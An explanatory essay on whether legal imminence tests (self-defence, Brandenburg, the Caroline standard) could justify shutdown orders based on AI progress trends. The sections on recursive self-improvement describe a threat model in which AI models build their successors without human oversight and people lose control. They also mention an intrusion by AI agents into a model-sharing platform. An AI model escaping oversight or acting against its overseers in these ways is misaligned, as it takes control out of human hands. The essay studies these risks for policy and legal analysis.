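# Legal imminence and warnings drawn from AI progress trends

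## What imminence means in law and what a trend-based AI warning claims

In law, an imminence test allows an otherwise forbidden response to a danger only if the danger is near, by whatever measure of nearness that branch of law uses. Most American states allow a plea of self-defence only against an imminent attack. Governments that strike an enemy first also appeal to imminence, usually by citing an 1842 diplomatic letter about the steamboat *Caroline*. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), American courts have protected the advocacy of lawbreaking unless it aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it.

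Some researchers and some frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) now warn that people could lose control of AI if current trends continue. Their main evidence is that AI does a growing share of the work of building AI, and that this work is speeding up. Can such evidence meet a legal test of imminence before any dangerous event has occurred? The question matters most for a shutdown order, which is a binding order from a government or court to stop training, using or releasing an AI model. It is hard to answer partly because lawyers use "imminence" to mean at least four different things.

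### What "imminent" can measure

Imminence ordinarily means that a harm will happen soon, but how soon depends on which event is timed. In *Self-Defense and Imminence*, the philosopher Steinhoff (2015) imagines an attacker about to fire a painless ray gun that will hurt its victim only in ten years. He counts the attack as imminent because he times the attack itself. Allhoff (2019), in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, times the death. He imagines Carl working outside a space station with two days of life support, and a colleague, Denise, about to cut his tether. Allhoff thinks Carl may shoot her even though his death is not imminent, but grants that others could reasonably interpret the danger differently. The choice of event would matter a good deal for AI, because a training run, the release of a model and an eventual catastrophe might be months or years apart.

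Imminence is different from probability, because a harm can be nearly certain and still far off. Allhoff recounts *Ha v. State*, a 1995 Alaska case. Buu came at Ha with a hammer and allegedly threatened to kill him, but Ha escaped. The next morning, Ha shot Buu in the back. He argued that Buu came from a violent family and would have carried out the threat. The court accepted that this fear might be reasonable but rejected his claim of self-defence, because inevitable harm is not the same as imminent harm.

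Courts and drafters also look at how far the harmful process has advanced. Steinhoff finds an assumption in German law that an attack is imminent only once the attacker has shown an intention to attack immediately. The Model Penal Code, which several American states have followed, is less strict. Its drafters would let a defender disable an assailant who is going to fetch reinforcements, provided the attack will come on "the present occasion".

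Finally, "imminent" can describe the defender's position, meaning whether he will have a later chance to act. The legal scholar Paul Robinson imagined a captive whose kidnapper has promised to kill him in a week. Each morning, when the kidnapper brings food, the captive could kill him and escape. *Defending Imminence* (Ferzan, 2004) explains that Robinson would not make the captive wait until the kidnapper attacks, because the need to respond has to be immediate, not the threat. But on the first morning the captive still has several chances left, and Robinson objected that the Model Penal Code's phrase "immediately necessary" might require him to wait for the last one.

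### Necessity, gravity and proportionality

Necessity concerns the choice of means. Other things being equal, someone who could stop an attacker by knocking her unconscious may not kill her instead. This example comes from a paper on cases in which several people could stop the same attack. *Necessity and Other-Defence* argues that the comparison of means should include what others can do, so killing is unnecessary if a bystander is able and willing to stop the attacker with less harm. By the same reasoning, a shutdown order would be unnecessary if the developer were going to pause anyway.

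Proportionality limits force even when nothing milder would work. The law may forbid killing a thief even if lethal force is the only way to stop him, because a theft cannot warrant a death. Gravity is the size of the threatened harm, and people easily mistake a very large harm for a near one. A one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe ten years from now may be grave enough to deserve attention today, but it is not near. Ferzan considers an argument from gravity for attacking another country before it acquires nuclear weapons, on the grounds that a nuclear war would do far more injury than the attack. She thinks this argument overrides the limits of self-defence instead of interpreting them, and that only extreme necessity could support it.

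Scholars disagree about whether imminence adds anything once a defender has shown that force is necessary. Allhoff thinks imminence is a proxy for necessity. A more distant threat leaves more opportunities to deal with it some other way, so distance is good evidence that force is unnecessary, but it should not matter where force really is necessary. Ferzan thinks imminence defines what counts as aggression. She tests the proxy view with a case in which B is having an affair with the wife of his friend A, who is armed and jealous. B reasonably believes that A will one day find out and shoot him, and that B will be too slow to defend himself when that happens. If necessity were enough, B would be permitted to kill A now, although A has done nothing to him and does not intend to. Allhoff doubts that the killing would ever be necessary, since B could move to another state, but accepts that it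 would be permitted if it were.

Steinhoff's view differs from both. He argues that when an attack is imminent, the standard of necessity is unusually generous to the defender, who need not accept even a slightly higher risk to spare the attacker. He thinks people may sometimes use force against more distant threats too, but under a separate justification with tighter limits, and the target may then be entitled to resist.

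On Allhoff's view, a sufficiently good forecast about AI could in principle substitute for imminence, provided that only early action would work. Ferzan's view requires that somebody has already begun to do something that counts as a threat, however accurate the forecast. Both write mainly about killing, though, so their conclusions cannot simply be applied to a shutdown order, which usually means the loss of money, jobs and useful research rather than a life.

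### Reasons for the requirement

The most common defence of the rule is that it limits error. The criminal-law scholar Joshua Dressler, whom Ferzan quotes, says people are much harder to predict than funnel clouds because they can change their minds; the risk of a mistake grows when the prediction reaches far ahead. An AI trend falls somewhere between the two in predictability, because it depends partly on technical regularities and partly on what managers, investors and governments decide.

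Waiting also leaves room for milder measures. Allhoff argues that if the threatened force is not imminent, there is no reason to respond with force now, and events may make doing so unnecessary. George Fletcher, another legal theorist, gives a political version, in which citizens gain the right to use force when the police can no longer step in. That version does not fit a shutdown order very well, because the state itself is acting. But the reasoning still applies to a government that has time to try inspections, reporting duties or a negotiated pause before it orders anyone to stop.

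The third reason is the risk of abuse. In *State v. Schroeder*, a 1978 Nebraska case, a prisoner stabbed a sleeping cellmate who had threatened him, and the court saw "a very real danger" in legalising preventive assaults based on threats alone. Ferzan cites several international lawyers with the same concern about states. They argued that without imminence each government would judge its own case, and any state could attack a neighbour by calling it a future threat. A government that could close a company based on a forecast could likewise use forecasts as a pretext.

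These protections increase the risk to the person under threat. Ferzan quotes Jeremy Horder's observation that a strict imminence rule is the best possible rule for aggressors, because the defender must wait until almost no doubt is left and may by then have lost the chance to act.

### How AI could speed up its own development

The warnings about AI rest on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design or train their own more capable successors with little or no human input. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the stages leading to RSI. At first, people wrote all the code. Then chatbots produced short snippets, which engineers copied into their own files. After that, coding agents could write and edit whole files, and later agents could run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last stage,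 which Anthropic had not reached when it wrote the piece, models would build and train their successors.

Progress accelerates because each better model does more of the work of making the next one, which then arrives sooner and can do still more. People still judge which problems matter and which results to trust, and as long as they do, their speed limits the whole process. Engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If AI did three-quarters of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would go only four times as fast. Anthropic has already met such a limit, when human review of code became a bottleneck.

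Anthropic does not regard RSI as inevitable. It describes three possible futures: the trend stalls, which it thinks unlikely; AI does most of the development while people set the direction; or models take over the whole process. In the third, rare faults in the behaviour of today's models could compound from one generation to the next until people lost control, or the models could prove well-behaved and capable enough to solve the problem themselves. Writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026) concludes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid RSI without human oversight.

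### Incidents, capabilities and trends

The most familiar evidence of danger is a harmful incident with victims and a date, such as a cyberattack in which somebody used an AI system. A measured dangerous capability is an earlier kind of evidence. Testers find that a model could do something harmful, whether or not anyone has made it do so. This evidence is often inconclusive. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

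A trend-based warning needs neither. It is a claim that danger is coming, inferred from the direction and speed of measured progress. Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, is a clear example. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. It discusses METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before. If such acceleration compounds, Cotra argues, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The measurement supports only the first step, that improvement has sped up. It does not show that the acceleration will compound, that it will lead to superintelligence, or that superintelligence would be dangerous, and a court could accept any one of these claims and reject the next. Cotra nevertheless considers METR's finding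 much bigger news about AI risk than the Hugging Face attack, an actual intrusion by AI agents into a platform for sharing models.

Anthropic's own safety policy contains a trigger of this type. According to Cotra, the company will treat progress as dramatically accelerated when it runs at twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and when AI is plausibly the cause. This is a trajectory threshold because it depends on a rate of change, or a projection from one. A level threshold depends on a quantity reaching a set value, such as a score on a test of hacking skill. Cotra also quotes Anthropic's share-sale filing, in which the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. "Imminently" there refers to a rate of progress, which can be reached without any harm close behind it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section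 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### A fictional case

Real measurements are messy and partly secret, so an invented example makes the legal question easier to see. A frontier developer reports these figures over four quarters:

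| Quarter | Research tasks done by AI unaided | Time needed for an equal capability gain | Pace compared with quarter 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12 months | 1× |
| 2 | 35% | 9 months | 1.3× |
| 3 | 55% | 6 months | 2× |
| 4 | 75% | 4 months | 3× |

No harm has occurred. An evaluator puts the chance that the trend leads to catastrophe at 20%. If it does, the median time to danger is 9 months, with an 80% range of 3 to 27 months.

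Those last figures are conditional. The chance of danger within nine months is 10%, because half of the 20% falls before that point, so "nine months" does not mean that danger is likely by then. If the 80% range leaves a tenth of the cases on either side, the chance is 2% within 3 months and 18% within 27 months. The trend is also consistent with very different futures. The pace grew by half in each of the last two quarters and is now three times where it started. It would stay there if growth stopped now, but four more quarters of the same growth would bring it to about fifteen times the starting pace.

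Whether the danger in this case is imminent depends on the test used. The danger is probably months away, if it comes at all. Catastrophe is less likely than not, but few people would board an aircraft with the same odds of crashing. The harmful process is well under way if it consists of handing research over to machines, but it has not begun if it starts only when a model does something dangerous. Whether there will be a later chance to act depends on the response time, which is missing from the table. This is the time from a decision to act until the danger has stopped, including proof, orders, compliance and checking.

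People who want the state to act against frontier AI development disagree about which facts should justify action. Some hold that a state may order a shutdown only when catastrophic harm is about to happen. Others favor a last-chance reading, under which a danger is imminent when waiting longer would remove the last effective opportunity to prevent it. Still others want legislators to set a trajectory threshold in advance, so that the state acts when AI progress reaches a stated speed, whether or not anyone can show that harm is near.

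## Brandenburg and the refusal to punish danger at an indefinite future time

American courts have used two tests for deciding when speech is dangerous enough to punish. In the 1950s they considered both the size and the probability of a feared harm, even if the harm might be years away. Since 1969 they have not let a state punish advocacy unless lawless action is near. Warnings based on AI trends would carry much more weight under the older test.

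### What Brandenburg requires

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had invited a television reporter to a rally on an Ohio farm. The film showed hooded figures, some of them armed, around a burning cross. In a speech, the leader said that if the President, Congress and the Supreme Court went on suppressing the white race, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". An Ohio court convicted him under a 1919 statute that made it a crime to advocate violence as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. The Supreme Court held that a state may forbid people to advocate force or lawbreaking only if their words are "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and likely to have that effect.

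A prosecutor must prove every part of this rule. The defendant must have advocated force or lawbreaking, which is more than teaching that violence is sometimes morally right, and must have been trying to bring about lawless action. That action must be both imminent and likely, so a speaker who hopes for a riot but is unlikely to start one cannot be convicted. The imminence requirement applies to the lawless action, not to any harm that might eventually follow from it. The Court did not say how soon the action must be expected to count as imminent. It also did not apply the test to the Klan speech. It struck down the statute because neither the statute's wording nor the judge's instructions to the jury distinguished advocacy from incitement.

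Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the test in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973). During an anti-war demonstration at Indiana University, between 100 and 150 people blocked a street, and the sheriff and his deputies moved to clear them. Gregory Hess, who was standing off the street, said loudly that "we'll take the fucking street later" (or "again"), and the sheriff arrested him. The Indiana courts found that he had meant to incite further lawless action and was likely to succeed. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Hess was at best counselling moderation for the present and at worst advocating illegal action at "some indefinite future time", which a state may not punish. Witnesses also testified that he did not seem to be addressing anyone in particular, so the Court doubted that he was advocating anything in the normal sense.

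Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that Hess could have meant more or less immediate action against the police, and that the trial court was entitled to understand him that way. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hess v. Indiana* points out that the dissenters did not question the test itself. Hess may well have meant that same afternoon, so a little vagueness about timing can be enough to defeat a prosecution. The Court's opinion does not settle how to treat a call for violence on a definite date some weeks away.

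### Time for discussion

The older standard came from *Schenck v. United States* (1919), a prosecution over pamphlets that urged resistance to the wartime draft. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for a unanimous Court, said that Congress may punish words that create "a clear and present danger" of an evil it has a right to prevent. He called this a question of proximity and degree. The test did not protect Schenck or several other opponents of the war, and the Court upheld their convictions. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Court described the pamphlet as an "insubstantial gesture" towards insubordination; its most inciting sentence asked readers to do their share to uphold the people's rights. Holmes soon began to dissent in such cases.

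In *Whitney v. California* (1927), Justice Louis Brandeis explained why the danger should have to be near. California had convicted Charlotte Anita Whitney of helping to found the state's Communist Labor Party, which according to the state advocated crime as a means to political change. Whitney had voted against a radical platform calling for a workers' revolution, according to Teaching American History's introduction to the case. The Supreme Court upheld her conviction. Brandeis accepted the result, partly because she had not raised the absence of danger at trial, but his opinion, which Holmes joined, reads like a dissent. He argued that no danger from speech is clear and present unless the evil may arrive before there is an opportunity for full discussion. If there is time to expose falsehoods and educate people, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence".

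Brandeis considered a danger imminent if it left no time for a milder remedy to work. A false rumour that sends a mob to the jail within the hour leaves no time for a reply, but a party programme leaves plenty. Allhoff similarly argues that imminence matters in self-defence because it is evidence that nothing gentler will work. Brandeis also required the harm to be serious. Even an imminent danger of trespass, he wrote, could hardly justify making it a felony to join a society which taught that pedestrians had a moral right to cross unfenced wasteland. But the gravity of a harm could not make up for its distance, and he wrote that "Men feared witches and burnt women" to show that fear of a serious harm was not enough by itself.

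### Gravity discounted by improbability

In 1948 federal prosecutors indicted the leaders of the American Communist Party under the Smith Act, which made it a crime to advocate the violent overthrow of the government or organise a group for that purpose. The defendants had not attempted an uprising. The trial judge told the jury to convict only if they intended to overthrow the government "as speedily as circumstances would permit", though circumstances might never have permitted it. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the requirement of a present danger was awkward for prosecutions like this one because few if any Communist sympathisers were advocating imminent violence.

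Judge Learned Hand dealt with the difficulty in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Dennis et al* (1950), the appeals decision that upheld the convictions. He wrote that courts must ask whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justifies as much interference with speech as is necessary to avoid the danger. In symbols, the state may act if

p × H > C

where p is the probability of the harm, H is its size, and C is the damage done by the restriction needed to prevent it. Hand did not expect judges to fill in numbers. He thought they had to compare the interests qualitatively, and that people would often disagree about the result.

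Hand deliberately left time out of the formula, explaining that he had substituted "improbability" for "remoteness". If two harms are equally probable, he argued, it is irrational to prevent the immediate one and tolerate the later one, unless we are indifferent to the people who come after us. Delay is relevant only because something may happen in the meantime to weaken the effect of the words, and because guesses about the more distant future are less reliable. Both already affect the estimate of probability, so a judge who also discounted a harm for the delay itself would count the delay twice.

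Hand also worried about letting the conspirators choose the moment. They planned to strike when the country was divided, in financial trouble or busy abroad, so a government that had to wait until they were ready would face the attack when it was least prepared. Horder later complained in the same way that the imminence rule in self-defence suits the aggressor.

The Supreme Court affirmed the convictions by six votes to two. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four of the justices, adopted Hand's formula and denied that the government must wait "until the putsch is about to be executed". He went further than Hand by refusing to make the probability of a successful revolution the criterion, because even a doomed attempt would do great physical and political damage. As evidence of the danger, he cited the party's discipline, similar uprisings abroad and the tense relations between the United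 States and countries that shared the defendants' ideology. Most of this evidence concerned a trend in world affairs, and none of it showed that the defendants were about to act.

### The two tests compared

Two invented cases show how far the tests can diverge. In the first, a pamphlet creates a 1% chance that its readers will kill a million people at some time in the future. In the second, a speech to an armed crowd creates a 90% chance that the crowd will kill 50 people tonight. The expected numbers of deaths are:

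- Pamphlet: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000
- Speech: 0.90 × 50 = 45

A judge who followed *Dennis* would weigh over 200 times as much expected harm against free speech in the case of the pamphlet as in the case of the speech to the crowd. A judge who followed *Brandenburg* would protect the pamphlet but let the state punish the speech to the crowd, provided that the speaker was trying to incite the crowd. At 1%, the pamphlet also fails the requirement that harm be likely. But even if the chance were 90%, which would make 900,000 expected deaths, the pamphlet would still be protected because the killing would lie at an indefinite future time.

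Hand's formula becomes hard to use when the possible harm is enormous. The First Amendment Encyclopedia observes that even a small probability could justify suppressing speech if the supposed harm were grave enough. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance comes to 8. No court could tell from testimony which probability was right, although its decision might depend on the difference.

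### Why the courts moved away from Dennis

The Supreme Court retreated in stages and gave few reasons. In *Yates v. United States* (1957) it overturned Smith Act convictions because the trial judge had allowed the jury to convict for mere advocacy, whether or not it tended to produce forcible action. In *Brandenburg* the Court overruled *Whitney* but left *Dennis* standing. It explained in a footnote that *Dennis* had upheld the Smith Act on the theory that the Act already contained the principle of imminent and likely lawless action. That explanation is hard to reconcile with what Vinson wrote about the putsch. Justice Hugo Black wrote separately that he understood the Court to be citing *Dennis* without endorsing the doctrine of clear and present danger.

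Justice William Douglas, who had dissented in *Dennis*, went through the cases since the First World War and concluded that the threats were "often loud but always puny", and that nervous judges devoted to the status quo had made them seem serious. If he was right, judges will tend to overestimate danger during periods of alarm. The formula offers little protection against this, particularly when the feared harm is revolution, because Vinson had called a society's ability to protect itself from armed internal attack its "ultimate value". When the harm H is that large, the formula permits punishment at almost any probability p.

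Hand himself had admitted that "all prophecy is a guess" and that courts using his standard might silence speech they should allow, but he argued that judges could not avoid the responsibility. *Brandenburg* relieves them of most of it, because witnesses can testify about whether a crowd was about to riot, but not in the same way about a revolution at an unknown date. The change did not refute Hand's argument that a future death matters as much as a present one. The history supports the narrower claim that courts are bad at working out which distant harms are probable, and that unpopular speakers suffer for the mistakes.

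The Supreme Court still referred to the formula in 1976, in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart*, a case about an order that restricted press coverage before a murder trial.

### What carries over to AI

*Brandenburg* does not directly govern an order to stop a training run, because training a model is not advocacy of lawbreaking. It would protect a blogger who urged developers to defy some future shutdown order. Brandeis's reason for the rule does not transfer easily to training either. Speech does harm by persuading people, who can hear the other side before they act, but counterarguments would not make a model safe if it became dangerous through its own behaviour.

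Speech law could still affect rules about what developers publish. Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute favour restrictions on dangerous AI, and in *Governing AI R&D* they examined which ones would survive in court (Mark and Scher, 2025). They expect judges to distinguish between a model's algorithms and its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. The First Amendment probably protects algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them. Mark and Scher think it probably doesn't protect weights, because they mainly instruct a machine and nobody discusses trillions of them individually.

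The argument draws on lawsuits about encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get a government licence before publishing a program called Snuffle. A federal district court agreed that software could be speech. The Ninth Circuit, as Mark and Scher read its decision, did not extend that protection to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. Other appeals courts have since held that code can be both expressive and functional, and have often upheld restrictions aimed at its function. The analogy between weights and object code is plausible but untested. Mark and Scher acknowledge the objection that a court may be unable to separate function from expression in a language model, because its function is to produce expression. As of September 2025 the Supreme Court had not decided whether software or the output of language models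 counts as speech.

The most serious obstacle is the doctrine of prior restraint, which concerns orders that forbid publication in advance rather than punish it afterwards. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused the government's request to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department study of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read the case as allowing such an order only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people, a phrase from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion. They think the government would have to meet this standard whenever it went to court to enforce a law classifying AI research.

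A government did win such a case in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). The magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article that supposedly explained how a hydrogen bomb works, and a federal district judge in Wisconsin blocked publication. He reasoned that some information is destructive enough to endanger the right to life, and with it the right to speak. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, so no higher court ruled on the injunction.

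Nobody could have built a hydrogen bomb in the week after reading the article, but the disclosure itself was immediate, and no later order could undo it. The judge gave great weight to the gravity of what might follow, so his reasoning was closer to Hand's than to the Court's in *Hess*. The same argument could be made against a developer about to publish a dangerous technique or release a model's weights. But a single trial court decision in a case that became moot is weak authority, and the judge knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that there had been no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI. The Hugging Face attack has since made some of the risk more concrete, but it does not prove that publishing a particular piece of research would cause a catastrophe.

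Licensing is easier to defend than censorship. Mark and Scher think a government could require approval before a developer releases a model if the rules set clear criteria, required prompt decisions, allowed appeals to a court, and made the government justify each refusal. A rule that did not target particular content would only have to be substantially related to an important public interest, while one that did would have to be narrowly drawn and serve a compelling interest. Neither standard requires an imminent harm. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that courts could accept future harms from AI as well, though they expect some judges to find help with biological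 weapons a more convincing danger than loss of control.

A complete shutdown would fall between these cases. Mark and Scher warn that if the First Amendment covers AI development, an outright moratorium could come close to a classic prior restraint. They also think the Amendment probably protects text that people write with a model's help. An order to switch off a widely used chatbot would therefore invite objections from its users, even if an order to halt a training run did not.

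### The fictional developer under Brandenburg

The developer in the fictional case has tripled its pace of progress in a year, and an evaluator puts the chance of eventual catastrophe at 20%. If a court applied *Brandenburg* literally, the case against the developer would fail because the developer has not advocated anything. Even if the court treated training more capable models as incitement, the requirement of purpose would not be met, because the developer is not trying to cause a catastrophe. The requirement that the harm be likely would also be hard to meet with a 20% chance.

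Imminence is the element that matters most for a trend-based warning. The chance of danger is 2% within three months and 10% within nine, and nobody can name a date, so the danger lies at an indefinite future time in the sense of *Hess*. Better forecasting might raise the overall probability from 20% to 90%, but if the timing stayed the same, the median would still be nine months away and the date would be no more definite.

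Brandeis's version of the test gives a less definite answer. Nine months is long enough for a public debate, but the debate would have to lead to something that slows the developer down, so a judge would compare the nine months with the time needed to arrange inspections, negotiate a pause or pass a law. A judge who followed Hand would begin with the size of the harm. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, a 20% chance amounts to 200,000 expected deaths. The judge would weigh that against the burden of a shutdown and ask whether a milder order would be enough. The nine months would affect only how far the judge trusted the 20%.

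## The Caroline standard and attacks that have not yet happened

The law on striking first developed from a dispute between two governments over a steamboat, the Caroline. It governs what one state may do to another, so it would apply directly if a government attacked a foreign AI project, but only by analogy if it closed a company at home. Governments have used this law to defend bombing nuclear facilities before the weapon they feared existed, which makes it the closest precedent for acting on AI progress trends.

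### The raid and the letters

In 1837 Britain faced a rebellion in Canada. Green's *Docking the Caroline* describes how rebels, most of them American citizens, occupied Navy Island on the British side of the Niagara River. A small American steamer, the *Caroline*, carried men and munitions to them. On the night of 29 December, British and Canadian forces crossed to the American shore, set the ship on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls. At least one American died.

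Britain said it had acted in self-defence. The American minister in London answered that British forces had faced no imminent danger, and waited more than three years for a reply. Meanwhile New York tried a British subject for murder over the raid, and the jury acquitted him. Waxman (2018), in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*, reviews a history of the affair by the law professor Craig Forcese, who reports that an American general put the risk of war at 50% in the autumn of 1841.

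Daniel Webster, by then the American secretary of state, wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive after crossing the border. Webster wanted to know why a warning to the people on board would have been useless, why the raiders could not wait for daylight, and why seizing the ship would not have been enough. Lord Ashburton, negotiating for Britain in 1842, accepted the principle and insisted that the raid satisfied it.

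Webster's formula does not contain the word "imminent", and most of his questions are about alternatives. The raid also did not forestall a future attack, since the insurgents had arrived on Canadian soil weeks earlier and had already shelled the mainland and ships on the river. Forcese finds it "astonishing" that lawyers now cite the affair in discussions of anticipatory self-defence, and Waxman admits making the same mistake.

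The formula became a general standard largely through repetition. The British lawyer Robert Jennings called the affair the *locus classicus* of self-defence in 1938, and the war crimes tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo cited the test, according to *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* (Deeks, 2015). Critics object that one incident cannot create customary law, which comes from what many states do in the belief that the law allows or requires it. Green compared the formula with the behaviour of states since 1945 and concluded that the formula is not itself current law but is still useful for understanding it.

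### Before and after an armed attack occurs

The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. Article 51 makes an exception for the "inherent" right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace. The defending state must immediately report its actions to the Council. Lawyers who favour a strict rule rely on the words "if an armed attack occurs", while their opponents rely on "inherent".

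On the strict reading, a state may not use force until someone has attacked it. Deeks gives several reasons for this position. A clear line is easier to apply than a vague one, and the Charter leaves threats that have not yet materialised to the Security Council. If both sides in a crisis may strike first, each also has a reason to strike before the other does. The strict reading now appears to be a minority view. Even Ian Brownlie, one of its defenders, conceded that a state may sometimes respond with force to apparently offensive operations before they have resulted in an attack.

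Many states and scholars accept anticipatory self-defence, which is force against an armed attack that has not begun but is imminent. They take "inherent" to preserve the right states had before the Charter, including whatever Webster's formula allowed. Their usual example is Israel's attack on the Egyptian air force in 1967, after Egypt had massed troops on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran. Israel met little criticism at the United Nations. Under Deeks's definition of this position, the defending state must be virtually certain that the attack will come and must know when, where and from whom. Waiting that long gives milder measures time to work and makes the adversary more likely to reveal its true intentions. The political scientist Michael Doyle objects that almost no use of force in history has met Webster's conditions.

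Others would let states act against developing threats, though the more cautious among them still want evidence of a particular danger. In one of Deeks's examples, a state could attack a weapons store if it had concrete intelligence that the owner was about to give nuclear weapons to terrorists, but not because it feared that the owner might do so someday. The American National Security Strategy of 2002, which Deeks quotes, went further and contemplated force even when the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain.

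The international lawyer Christopher Greenwood gives a good reason to interpret imminence somewhat flexibly. A government can do almost nothing to protect its people once an enemy has launched a weapon of mass destruction, so he thinks such an attack may count as imminent earlier than a conventional one. On this view, a graver harm can count as imminent when it is further off, which Brandeis refused to allow in speech cases. Deeks adds that the use of these weapons is particularly hard to predict.

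Nobody disputes that the Security Council may authorise force against a threat to the peace, even if no attack is near. This power would be of limited use for AI, because the United States and China, the two leading countries in the field, both have a veto.

### Whether necessity can replace imminence

Thomas Oakley, a retired American military lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026) that Webster's test is about necessity and that imminence is only one factor in it. He thinks the debate has wrongly focused on imminence. An imminent border skirmish may not call for force, but a more distant threat might if it will soon become impossible to stop.

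Oakley would make a state prove three things before it strikes. Its adversary must have threatened or committed an armed attack, or "measures tantamount to one". Alternatives to force must have failed or be impracticable. Competent intelligence must also indicate that an armed response is required now to protect national security interests.

Oakley thinks that a weapons programme's "trajectory itself begins to satisfy" the first condition if a state is building an arsenal that poses an existential threat and has both the intent and the capability to use it. He relies on the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, who held that a state may counter an attack once the enemy has made an apparently irrevocable commitment to it. Oakley does not require intelligence about a planned strike. In a version of the last-chance reading, he holds that it may be enough that the adversary will soon reach "strategic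 immunity", the point at which the consequences of attacking it would be too severe.

The main objection concerns who decides whether force is necessary. Dill, in *Threats to State Survival as Emergencies in International Law*, observes that the International Court of Justice reviews whether an armed attack occurred. The Court has called necessity "strict and objective" but has hardly tested it. In the 2003 *Oil Platforms* case, about American attacks on Iranian installations, the Court did not determine whether the United States had peaceful alternatives. It pointed out instead that the United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms, which suggested that the Americans had not seen the attacks as necessary. Dill concludes that after an armed attack, the victim state in practice determines whether it needs to use force.

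If Dill is right, Oakley's proposal loosens the condition that courts enforce and relies more on the one they leave to the state using force. "National security interests" also covers far more than self-defence. Webster, who asked why the British could not have waited until morning, would probably have rejected it. Oakley can reply that governments already call almost anything imminent. He would require them to explain publicly what they knew and why nothing else would have worked, though in practice they may do so only after using force.

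### Reactors and enrichment plants

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel said that Iraq intended to use it to make nuclear weapons, and that an attack on a working reactor would have spread radioactive material over the city. Israel was claiming self-defence against a bomb that did not yet exist, at what it considered the last safe moment to prevent one. In Resolution 487 the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and noted that Iraq had accepted international safeguards on its nuclear activities. Deeks explains that states did not think Iraq's programme had become a tangible threat to use force, let alone an imminent attack.

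The raid removed the reactor but probably strengthened Iraq's desire for a bomb. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used newly available Iraqi sources and found that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Israel's forecast had been premature, and acting on it helped to make it true. Without the reactor, Iraqi scientists had to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but a decade later they were close to being able to build a weapon.

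In 2007 Israel bombed a nearly finished reactor near al Kibar in Syria, and almost no government objected. The strike did not meet Webster's test either, since Syria was some time away from producing material for a bomb. Deeks considers several reasons for the different reaction. Syria had built its reactor in secret, with North Korean help, and the CIA later made a strong case that it was meant to produce plutonium for weapons. Iraq had built Osirak openly and could have used it for peaceful purposes. Deeks doubts that these differences explain everything. She suggests that governments may have become more tolerant of early strikes against such programmes, but acknowledges that a single case cannot prove it. Silence is also weak evidence of a change in the law, because governments have many reasons not to complain.

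The strikes on Iran raised the same question on a larger scale. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the level power stations normally need, but in March the US director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

Defenders of the Israeli strikes made two legal arguments. The first was that Iran, whose leaders had called for Israel's destruction, was close to having a bomb, and that Israel had to use its last good opportunity to stop it. The second was that the two countries were already in an armed conflict, because Iran had fired missiles at Israel in 2024 and supported armed groups that were fighting it. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence, meaning that it had helped another state defend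 itself, so its case depended largely on Israel's.

The argument from an existing conflict avoids the problem of imminence, but it would not help a government that wanted to strike a data centre in a country it was at peace with. The argument from a last opportunity would be more useful, and governments still make it. Writing in April 2026, Oakley mentions a recent campaign in which a state claimed it had to act before its adversary became immune to attack. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* takes the strict view of a later American operation against Iran, arguing that neither Security Council authorisation nor self-defence against an armed attack could justify it.

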